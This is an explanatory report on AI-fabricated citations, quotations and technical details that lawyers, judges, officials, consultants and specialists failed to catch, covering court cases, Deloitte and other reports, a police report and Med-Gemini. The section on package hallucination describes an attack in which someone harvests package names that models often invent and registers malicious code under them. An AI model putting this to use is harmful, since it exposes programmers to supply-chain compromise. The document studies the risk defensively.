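Unlike State Farm's lawyers, the opposing lawyers in *Noland v. Land of the Free* had the chance to answer the false citations, but they missed them. Sylvia Noland had brought 25 claims against her former employer and lost before trial. The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025) describes the appeal as otherwise unremarkable, and the judges published their decision because of what they found in her lawyer's briefs. Of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief, 21 were false. Proskauer's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that a few of the cases did not exist. Noland's lawyer admitted that the false quotations came from AI.

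The employer's lawyers had the brief, a financial interest in discrediting it and time to prepare an answer. They did not tell the court about any fabrication, and apparently learned of it only when the judges ordered Noland's lawyer to explain himself. The court fined him $10,000 but declined to make him pay the employer's legal fees as well, citing the employer's failure to alert it.

Most of the false quotations in *Noland* were attached to real cases, so checking that the cases existed would not have exposed them. A reader had to open the decision and search for the quoted words. The employer's lawyers may also have felt little need to read closely, since they had already won in the lower court and the appeal raised no new legal question. Deloitte's report for the Australian government, covered in the next section, also attributed an invented quotation to a real judgment.

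This is strong evidence that reviewers sometimes don't check sources, even where the rules give them good reason to. It is hard to believe that a reader checked all 21 false quotations and objected to none. The content of the quotations may still have mattered, because ones that sounded wrong for California employment law might have prompted the lawyers to open at least one of the cases.

Noland's own lawyer had the same duty first. In its summary of the ruling, TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors, quotes the judges as saying that lawyers have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite. The lawyer had argued that he didn't know AI could invent authorities, but the judges rejected that excuse.

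### Trust in legal research products

Schwartz used a general chatbot. Some lawyers assume that products designed for legal research are safe, and two federal appeals courts addressed that assumption in 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, made by the company that owns Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the judges warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

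The lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit decision of 18 February, named Casetext and vLex, two other legal research services, among her sources. The court did not determine which source had produced the errors. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The judges also cited Charlotin's database, in which they then counted 239 US cases involving lawyers. Eight months later, Vaquill counted 587, though the two counts may use different definitions.

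These admissions are weaker evidence about the products than about the lawyers. A lawyer facing sanctions has a reason to name a respected tool instead of a free chatbot, and courts seldom check the claim. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named any tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. The figures are still consistent with the tests described earlier, in which legal research tools often gave wrong or unsupported answers.

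A court may treat a fabricated citation as an honest mistake if the lawyer relied on a legal research service. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's sworn statement cited a Wisconsin criminal case that didn't exist. Charlotin records that the federal court in California attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, found it neither reckless nor in bad faith, and imposed no sanction.

The lawyers in *Gharavi* trusted a research service much as Keech trusted Copeland and LoDuca trusted Schwartz. We don't know that any of them weighed the citations and found them convincing. They were reassured by where the citations came from. An invented citation that looks typical of the field benefits from that trust because it gives the lawyer no reason to doubt it.

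### Invented law in judges' own orders

Wilner's fear had already come true in Georgia. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. In American state courts, the winning side often prepares an order for the judge to sign.

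On appeal, the wife pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The husband's lawyer did not address this, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were bogus. One of the bogus citations supported a demand that the wife pay his legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

The trial judge is the reader who matters most here. He was given the order to sign, he could have looked up any case in it, and the result affected a family. We don't know whether he read the citations and accepted them or signed without reading them closely. But he was the one person whose job was to decide whether the law supported the order, and he signed it with the fake citations in it. The order had legal force until the wife's appeal succeeded.

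Law clerks in federal judges' chambers also normally check a draft's citations before the judge releases it. Two federal judges withdrew decisions in July 2025 after that check failed. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had ruled in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer wrote to him that the opinion contained quotations that didn't appear in the cited cases and misstated how some of those cases had ended. Neals later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for an explanation, that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. The draft had then gone out before the usual citation check.

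Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting how public schools teach about diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), his order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, misidentified the parties, quoted text that was not in the state's legislation and attributed sworn statements to people who didn't exist. Wingate replaced the order after the state's lawyers asked about the errors. He told Senator Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity to help draft it, and that the draft had reached the public docket before its final review.

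The mistakes in Wingate's order were easier to notice than those in *Booth*. Nobody needs to know constitutional law to notice a wrong list of plaintiffs, and the state's lawyers could compare the quoted legislation with the real text. People involved in a case are better placed than other readers to notice inventions about that case, just as Hodges knew he had never edited a book credited to him. But they have to look up an invented precedent like anyone else.

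Both judges blamed a check that their staff had skipped. If they are right, the two episodes are little evidence of how well a chambers' normal review catches fabrications, but they do show that a decision can be published in a judge's name before anyone has compared its quotations with their sources. The judges had reason to blame a lapse in procedure, since the alternative was that they or their clerks had read the false passages and noticed nothing.

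The Fifth Circuit was not satisfied with Wingate's explanation that the errors were clerical. On 22 October 2026 it set aside the later injunction in the case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, and ordered the lower court to assign another judge. Dechert also reports that a state judge in Oklahoma admitted to an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. He both wrote the order and was its last reader before publication, so it had no separate check.

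An invented case in a court order does more harm than one in a brief, because lawyers may cite the order as authority. Even a decision that exposes a fake case puts its name into the record. Castel printed the full false *Varghese* opinion as an appendix to his own, so a search for the name can now return a genuine federal document. A reader who doesn't open that document could take it as evidence that the case exists, much as an author might trust a false entry in Google Scholar. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases represent fake authorities that appear in real decisions.

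The table sets out how six of these fabrications came to light.

| Case | Kind of fabrication | Who caught it | By what step | Who had read it before without noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Invented cases, later with invented opinions | Avianca's lawyers, then the judge | Searched for the cases | The lawyer who signed the brief, reading for style |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Invented cases, and false quotations from real ones | The special master, who found two errors; the filing lawyers found the others on his order | Looked up authorities he wanted to read, then ordered a check of every citation | Lawyers at two firms |
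| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | Mostly false quotations from real cases, and a few invented cases | The appeal court | Compared the quotations with the decisions | The employer's lawyers, who answered the brief |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* (Georgia) | Two invented cases in a trial court's order | The wife, on appeal | Reported that the cases did not exist | The trial judge who signed the order |
| Shareholders' suit against CorMedix (New Jersey) | False quotations and misstated outcomes in a judge's opinion | A defence lawyer | Compared the opinion with the cases it cited | The judge's chambers, which had skipped its check of citations |
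| *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (Mississippi) | An invented case, false legislative text, wrong parties and nonexistent witnesses in a judge's order | The state's lawyers | Compared the order with the legislation and the case file | The judge's chambers, which had skipped its final review |

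## Invented sources in government and consultancy reports

Unlike a legal brief, a report that a government has paid for usually has no opponent looking for mistakes in it. Both the client and the consultancy want the findings delivered. In the best-known cases, outsiders found the invented sources only after publication.

### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations, for example by suspending their payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to check whether the system's software followed law and policy. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and delivered a 237-page final report dated 4 July 2025, which described undetected defects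 and poor documentation. Soon after DEWR published the report, the Australian Council of Social Service cited it in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* as grounds for scrapping the system.

On 22 August a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four works in the footnotes. DEWR (2025) later released the correspondence under freedom of information law. Two of the works were books credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them, a supposed study of the welfare agency Centrelink, six times with page numbers. The third was a 2012 journal article credited to Carolyn Adams, which nobody could find. The fourth citation gave the right author, journal, volume and issue for a real article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title.

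Five days later the journalist sent more questions, which are in a second set of documents from DEWR (2025). These concerned *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used software to claim, often wrongly, that welfare recipients owed it money. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" as saying, in paragraphs 25 and 26, that the government must have evidence of a debt. The judge was Jennifer Davies, and her 2019 orders, which the parties had agreed on, contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte also gave the case a mismatched identifier, a court citation that belongs to an unrelated migration case. The invented quotation sounds right for a robodebt case, so a reader would have had to open the orders to find the problem.

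### How Chris Rudge knew

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had prompted the journalist's questions. He first noticed a book credited to Crawford with a title that suggested a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". In Accounting Times' *Deloitte to refund government after using AI in $440k report* (2025), he explained that he works in the area and knows what his colleagues have written. After finding one fake, he looked for others and eventually counted up to 20 errors.

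Most readers would have found the book plausible. Crawford is an expert on public law, the title combined the rule of law with welfare administration, and the supposed publisher, Federation Press, had published her real book on the Australian constitution. She had also written blog posts with similar titles. The title would have looked typical to a general lawyer, but Rudge knew the field well enough to find it preposterous.

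He had the advantage of knowing particular people, much like scholars who find themselves credited with papers they never wrote. That knowledge would probably not have helped him with another fake in the same report, an article on planning software releases credited to Björn Regnell of Lund University in Sweden, but anyone could have exposed it by searching for the article.

### What the firm and the department had checked

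DEWR's staff checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July they sent Deloitte a list of what they called formatting issues. Three links led to a "page not found" error, others had a stray space in the address, and some page numbers were missing or out of place. But Deloitte's references to the Crawford books and the Adams article had no links, so clicking on links could not expose them. This case has better evidence than most about what a reader did. As far as the emails show, the staff were checking whether the document worked and weren't fooled by a convincing title.

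After the newspaper asked questions, the staff checked the references one by one and could not find six more academic works, including Regnell's. They still missed some errors. Two footnotes placed the same article by Carney in different journals, and the staff marked both as accurate. They had presumably confirmed that the article existed without checking the rest of the reference.

In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that, just before finishing the report, its team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format draft citations. For the citations, the team gave the AI its full source list and a style guide. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, which uses OpenAI models. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology on 14 October,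 Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Asking a model to complete a citation can easily produce a fabricated one, because the model fills any gap in the draft with something plausible. People who think of the task as formatting also see little reason to check whether the source has changed.

DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without disclosing that AI had caused them, and asked for a refund of the last instalment of the fee. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee. Some later reports give the refund as US$290,000, but that was the whole fee in US dollars.

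The corrected report appeared on DEWR's website on 3 October. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, along with the invented quotation. It had also disclosed using a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rudge took the disclosure as a confession that AI had caused the errors. However, it describes a tool that DEWR had approved for analysing the software's code. That tool was separate from ChatGPT and MyAssist, which Deloitte's letter had blamed.

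Deloitte told DEWR that its Chief Risk Officer had directed a comprehensive independent review of the report before sending this version. DEWR still had to replace the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections" (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

### A health plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a ten-year staffing plan for its health service. Deloitte wrote the 526-page plan, which cost nearly C$1.6 million. It had been on the government's website for six months when The Independent, a local news site, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that at least four of its citations were to papers that did not exist or could not be found.

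The reporter, Justin Brake, searched for the papers and wrote to researchers named as their authors. Two of the references were blended citations. One named Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, as a co-author of a study on the cost-effectiveness of a programme for keeping nurses in rural areas. Her team had studied rural nursing but had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. The other listed six co-authors for Gail Tomblin Murphy, also a nursing researcher, who had worked with only three of them.

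A third reference, about stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic, linked to an unrelated article in the correct journal. Brake reported in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* that the society that owns the journal had read his earlier story and confirmed that it never published the cited article.

Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations". A complaint to the province's accounting regulator was unsuccessful. The regulator replied that it does not register Deloitte Inc., the company that held the government's contract, according to FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (2026).

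### The White House and South Africa

The White House's *Make America Healthy Again* (MAHA) report on children's health, also from May 2025, cited nonexistent studies and credited others to the wrong authors or journals. PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations* describes the fakes as correctly formatted, with reputable journals and realistic DOIs. But the Washington Post also found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in its output, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Readers don't need medical knowledge to spot such a marker, so its presence in the published report suggests, as the "XXXX" entries at NeurIPS did, that the people who cleared the report did not read the references closely.

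South Africa published a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 and withdrew it 17 days later. The civil rights group Article One found at least six invented sources among the 67 in the bibliography, and News24 reported that several of the cited journals didn't exist. An invented journal is easier to catch than an invented article in a real journal, because a librarian or a researcher in the field may notice the unfamiliar name. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for the people in charge of drafting and quality assurance, so the draft had evidently been through some quality control.

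Consultancies have also had to withdraw reports published under their own names. In 2026 GPTZero examined a KPMG report on AI agents and judged only five of its 45 citations correct. According to The Indian Express article *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, UBS, Transport for London and two other organisations also told the *Financial Times* that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. These organisations could recognise false statements about themselves without looking anything up.

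### Do the findings survive?

Deloitte said in both countries that the false references did not affect its findings. The US health department called the errors in the MAHA report "minor citation and formatting errors" and said the substance was unchanged.

The speed of these assurances is a reason to doubt them. On 22 August, within seven hours of receiving the first questions, Deloitte wrote to DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. That afternoon it had proposed telling the newspaper that "the content of each article referenced is accurate", although some of the works did not exist. Questions five days later exposed the false quotation in the body of the report. The White House posted a revised MAHA report within hours, which is long enough to delete or swap a reference but hardly long enough to reconsider the claims it supported.

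Still, the defence can be right. Deloitte's main findings in Australia concerned how the software behaved, and it based them on code, internal documents and interviews, so removing Crawford's nonexistent books from the footnotes doesn't change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the same system separately and found that agencies had cancelled people's payments unlawfully, as Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* notes.

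Rudge disagreed, saying nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. But DEWR had agreed to that use of AI, and the false citations are not direct evidence of mistakes in the code analysis. They matter indirectly, because outside readers can't inspect the code and have to trust that Deloitte was careful. The footnotes are one of the few places where they can check that.

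The defence is weakest when the invented source was the evidence for a claim. Deloitte told Newfoundland and Labrador that local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy, citing the study that Tomblin Murphy said does not exist. Establishing that claim requires a cost comparison. It may well be true, since local recruits don't need relocation packages, but the government was paying for evidence to guide its hiring. The claim that respiratory therapists' work became more stressful in the pandemic is different, because few people would doubt it.

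The table shows the results of the same test for five claims, with what is left of each when the false reference is removed. The last claim is from a report on loyalty schemes by EY, another of the four largest firms.

| Claim | What the writers cited | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Australian government must have evidence that a debt is owed | An invented quotation from a judge | The real court orders, which a lawyer would have to read |
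| Australia's welfare software should have a modular design | A real article by Carney under a false title | Deloitte's own argument about software |
| Local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective | A nonexistent study | A reasonable guess about relocation costs |
| Respiratory therapists had more stress in the pandemic | A nonexistent article | Common knowledge |
| Unredeemed loyalty points are worth US$200 billion | A nonexistent McKinsey report | A blog post |

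The Carney reference shows why correcting a title may not be enough. The journalist pointed out that Carney's article argues against excessive restrictions on welfare, but Deloitte had cited it to support a modular software design. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that modular software would leave more room for human judgment. Deloitte's argument for the design may be a good one, but it doesn't show that Carney's article supported the design.

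Deloitte's first list of corrections is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the AI had only completed and formatted citations, because each false citation should then have had a real source behind it. Deloitte replaced six citations to various pages of the Centrelink book with a single chapter that Crawford had written with two colleagues. It replaced the Adams article, supposedly about social security and behaviour, with one Adams had written about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. Deloitte put "Cf" (compare) before this reference, which lawyers do when a source bears on a point without directly supporting it. It looks as if someone searched afterwards for a real publication by the same author. Rudge thought that the original citations were "tokens of legitimacy", works that Deloitte had cited but not read. If he is right, the findings still stand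 because they never relied on the references, which is a poor defence of a report that a government bought as expert advice.

EY withdrew its report on loyalty schemes in 2026 after GPTZero said more than 70% of the report's 27 citations were invented or incorrect. Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* reports that EY gave US$200 billion as the value of the whole market in loyalty points and, a few pages later, as the value of unredeemed points alone. EY credited the second figure to McKinsey, but GPTZero traced it to an obscure blog on financial technology. The *Canberra Times* had already used the EY report in a news story.

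## False technical details that specialists accepted

False technical details come without a reference to look up, but some are easy to check. Football results and software packages are on public lists, and anyone can test a claim about how a program behaves by running the program. Readers catch other errors, such as a wrong word in a medical report, only if they question that word.

### A football match that never took place

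West Midlands Police wanted supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv kept away from its match against Aston Villa, scheduled for 6 November 2025 in Birmingham. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on conditions for public events, agreed on 16 October. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the force for a written report of its evidence, and wanted the information to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

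The report the force supplied for a meeting on 24 October stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists this claim first among eight inaccuracies. Cooke was the chief inspector of constabulary, who examines how well police forces work. Someone his inspectors interviewed told them that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

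The details in the sentence are ordinary. The clubs and the competition (the group stage of the Europa Conference League) are real, and the date is exact. Only the combination is false, as in a blended citation. The sentence also contains no accusation, so readers have no reason to argue with it.

A search of either club's past results, or a phone call to the police in London, would have exposed the false match. The officers had already asked the Dutch police about Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which led to serious disorder. If Maccabi had played in London only a year before that, the police there could have described how they handled it. Cooke notes that the force spoke only to the Dutch police. However, that conversation took place on 1 October, and the London match may have been added to the file too late for anyone to follow it up.

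Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, exposed the error on 1 December, more than five weeks after the report. According to The Jewish Chronicle, he told a committee of MPs that the two clubs had never played each other and that West Ham had played a different match that day.

It took the force's leaders another six weeks to tell the MPs where the sentence came from. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how their explanation changed. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he blamed a Google search and told the MPs that the force didn't use AI. On 12 January he wrote to them that the source was Copilot. The National (2026) reports that he had believed the Google explanation until the previous Friday. The committee accepted that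 nobody had told him, but criticised him for not finding out, since others in the force already knew. Someone had apparently used Copilot without authorisation, which may be why its use took so long to emerge.

The panel made its original decision eight days before it received the report, so the false match can't have caused it. But the chair intended to use the report to reconsider the question from scratch, and the ban stayed in place. The report's other errors, mostly about the disorder in Amsterdam, mattered more. The table compares five of the report's claims with what Cooke or Lord Mann found.

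| Claim in the police report | What the records or the Dutch police showed |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The clubs had never met |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Maccabi supporters seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
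| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Others came from people. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", and the Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when describing an Israeli match in Paris. A reader of the report could not have told which errors came from Copilot and which came from people.

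Officers could have corrected at least the claim about the river, because the force had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which record that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, meaning that officers too readily accepted information that fitted their expectations of Maccabi's supporters. That explains the Amsterdam claims well, since they all made the supporters seem more dangerous. It explains the West Ham match less well, because a match without reported trouble doesn't strengthen the case for a ban, and a simpler explanation for that error is that nobody looked the match up.

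Cooke also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. Yet someone at the most senior level of the force approved the report. The committee thought the panel didn't challenge it enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. *The Sunday Times* obtained the report and did the basic check of asking the Dutch police, who didn't recognise parts of it.

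### One word in a brain scan report

Anyone can find out that a match is false, but in medicine a reader may need to know the field to notice an error, and may miss it even then.

*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) introduced part of Med-Gemini, a family of Google models adapted for medicine. One of the models writes reports on three-dimensional CT scans of the head, and a sample report in the paper includes an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", an infarct being tissue that has died because its blood supply failed. The brain has no basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery carries blood to the brainstem.

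The phrase looks right partly because radiologists are used to reading "left basilar" followed by a technical noun. Elsewhere in the same paper, a human radiologist's report correctly describes "left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the left lung.

This phrase was displayed prominently. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), which announced the model, highlighted the finding in green because the radiologist who first reported on the scan had missed the infarct. Somebody presumably compared the words with the scan to confirm that the model was right. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them corrected the term. Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, noticed it and told Google.

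This is stronger evidence than most of the fabricated references that experts can look straight at an error and accept it. They probably read the phrase as "basal ganglia". The surrounding text was also rough, which might have made a careful reader slow down. The report rules out bleeding four times, and the sentence after the one describing the infarct states that no infarction is visible, though a radiologist would probably take that to mean no recent infarction.

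In the paper's evaluation, a radiologist with access to the scans compared the model's reports on 92 head and neck scans with the original reports. The radiologist considered which report captured more of the important findings and whether each would lead to the right care, and judged that 53% of the model's reports would. Among the model's reports that fell short because the original was clearly better, about half of the problems were missed findings and the other half were hallucinations, such as cysts or bleeding around the brain that weren't there.

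This radiologist caught many fabrications because they conflicted with the scan. The scan can't reveal a wrong name for an infarct that is in the right place, and that error would hardly matter on this grading scale.

The radiologist who reviewed the paper's sample reports did object to the wording of another one. That report, one of four describing chest X-rays taken from the front, mentions an "increased ap diameter", which means that the chest is deeper than normal from front to back. The paper prints the radiologist's objection that doctors usually see this on an X-ray taken from the side, which the model didn't have. The detail fits the rest of the report, which describes a patient whose lungs hold too much air, a condition that often comes with a deep chest. To spot the problem, the radiologist had to consider whether someone could see this on an X-ray taken from the front.

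Moore and Google disagreed about what kind of error "basilar ganglia" was. Google first changed the word to "basal" in its announcement without saying so, although the figure was supposed to show the model's output. After Moore objected publicly, Google restored the original word. In the caption, Corrado and Barral now describe "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and say the meaning is unchanged. The Verge found medical experts who took the error more seriously. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought a hallucination much more likely than a typing error. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, said the two extra letters were "a big deal" because doctors usually treat problems in the basal ganglia and the basilar artery very differently.

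Google trained the model on 657,719 CT scans and their written reports, so it could test its explanation by counting how many of the reports contain "basilar ganglia". Corrado and Barral give no such count. If the phrase is common in the reports, the model copied a human error. If it is rare or absent, the model probably blended two terms that often occur in similar reports.

Google has the better argument about the meaning. The basal ganglia are on both sides of the brain, while the single basilar artery runs along the middle, so "left" and "ganglia" together leave a neurologist in little doubt. The error is closer to a misprint than to an invention, like a misspelled reference that a reader can still identify. The case is still useful because, if Google is right that the error is common, doctors have seen it many times in genuine reports and have learned to read past it.

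Errors that doctors overlook can cause trouble later, when software uses the same text. Shah told The Verge about a patient whose pathology result was positive for cancer but was mistakenly recorded as negative in the notes. An AI tool that read the notes then kept repeating the wrong result. The error in the notes was also human, and the tool had no way to determine which record was right.

### Flaws that nobody could reproduce

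Programmers have an advantage over doctors and police officers because they can often test a claim by running the code. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have had to do this for a long series of false reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, described in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) how AI-generated reports of security flaws were exhausting them. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations by his estimate, so the maintainers can't safely ignore a report just because it looks doubtful.

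A security report usually names the faulty part of the code and describes an input that makes it misbehave. Suppose a report claims that a very long web address makes curl write past the end of a block of memory, which an attacker could exploit. The claim sounds right because curl is written in C, and C programs have often had such flaws. A maintainer can first search the source code for the function the report names and, if it doesn't exist, reject the claim within seconds.

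If the function exists, checking the report takes longer. The maintainer has to read the function and the code that calls it, because an earlier step may already reject long addresses. Alternatively, the maintainer can ask for a working example and run it. When Mata's lawyers were asked for proof in court, they went back to ChatGPT for the text of the cases, and it fabricated that too. A chatbot can describe a false crash just as easily, but the maintainer can run the example and see that curl doesn't crash.

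Even after a failed test, a reporter can claim that the maintainer tested the wrong thing, because some real flaws appear only on certain systems or with unusual settings. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes Stenberg's complaint that reporters go to extreme lengths to defend their findings, and that false reports sometimes take "a long time to debunk". A claim that took the reporter a minute to make may take several people an afternoon to disprove.

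Money was part of the problem. Since April 2019, curl had run a bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws. According to The Stack, Stenberg said it had paid more than $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But someone who reported an invented flaw lost nothing if the maintainers rejected it.

LWN, a news site for open-source software, describes what Stenberg tried before he ended the bug bounty. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then the admissions stopped. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better, but false reports kept coming. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the reason given in the new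 policy, that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

These measures dealt with who sent reports and why, because the maintainers couldn't tell true reports from false ones by how they were written. Refusing everything written with AI would also have excluded good reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish report saying Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

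Stenberg complains of losing time, not of being fooled. The curl maintainers are unusually hard to fool because the reports describe their own code and they expect to test each claim before changing anything. Hodges was in a similar position when he read about a book he had supposedly edited. A project whose maintainers had less time, or hadn't written the code themselves, might accept a harmless "fix" for a flaw that never existed. Nobody would then have a reason to discover the mistake, so the known cases may make programmers seem better at catching false reports than they are.

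### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A chatbot writing a program may call for a package that nobody has published. Most package names are short and describe what the package does, so an invented name that suits the task looks like a real one.

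*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured eight models and found that, on average, 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. The average includes some very small models, which tend to have higher rates. Nearly half of the recommendations from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (48,330 of 100,896) were for nonexistent packages.

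The rate also depends on how researchers count, as it does for references. Python's standard library modules come with the language, so PyPI doesn't have to list them. If the researchers had counted those modules as invented, the rate would have been 32.3%.

The researchers also tried seven ways of reducing the rate. Giving the models retrieved information reduced it the most, to 11.5%. The other six produced rates from 19.0% to 32.3%, and three of them made the problem worse.

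*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found lower rates of invention in newer models. It gave five newer models requests that users had originally sent mostly to GPT-3.5. The answers used 403 different Python modules, 47 of which did not exist. In the original conversations, every module name that appeared in hundreds of code samples was real. Popularity is therefore a fairly good sign that a package exists, just as a reference cited by dozens of papers usually does. The newer models also tended to invent different names from one another.

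An invented package name that recurs could be exploited in an attack. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that an attacker could put many programming questions to popular models, collect the false names that come up often, and register packages containing harmful code under those names. Collecting names on that scale is evidently feasible, since researchers in an earlier study described in *PackMonitor* put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and gathered more than a million package recommendations. One-off inventions, like those in the newer models, would be much less useful to an attacker, who would have to guess which name the next programmer will receive.

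When a chatbot invents a package name, a programmer normally finds out without having to remember to check, because the installer looks the name up in the registry and reports an error if it isn't there. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installer installs the attacker's code without that error. The package may even do what the chatbot said it would do.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package name as hallucinated if the registry doesn't contain it, or if somebody first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This definition also catches legitimate new packages that happen to have a name a model had already made up. But the registration date gives a programmer something to check besides the name. If a chatbot recommends a package as the usual choice for a job and the registry shows that someone created it last week, the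 recommendation can't have come from knowledge of that package.

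## Experiments on whether expertise protects readers

Court orders and news reports seldom record what readers were thinking when they missed a fabrication. Experiments come closer because researchers make up the false items and collect an answer from every participant, including those who notice nothing. The results are therefore not limited to fabrications that someone caught. However, few experiments have used citations, and most of the evidence about experts comes from research on knowledge and memory.

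### Claiming to know terms that do not exist

Overclaiming means claiming to know a concept, person or event that does not exist. Researchers measure it by mixing invented items into a list of real ones. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that in one early study, as many as one in five consumers had opinions about imaginary products.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied who overclaims most. In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve terms were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and the researchers had invented the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented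 terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same happened in other subjects, and people who felt strong in biology overclaimed about biology in particular.

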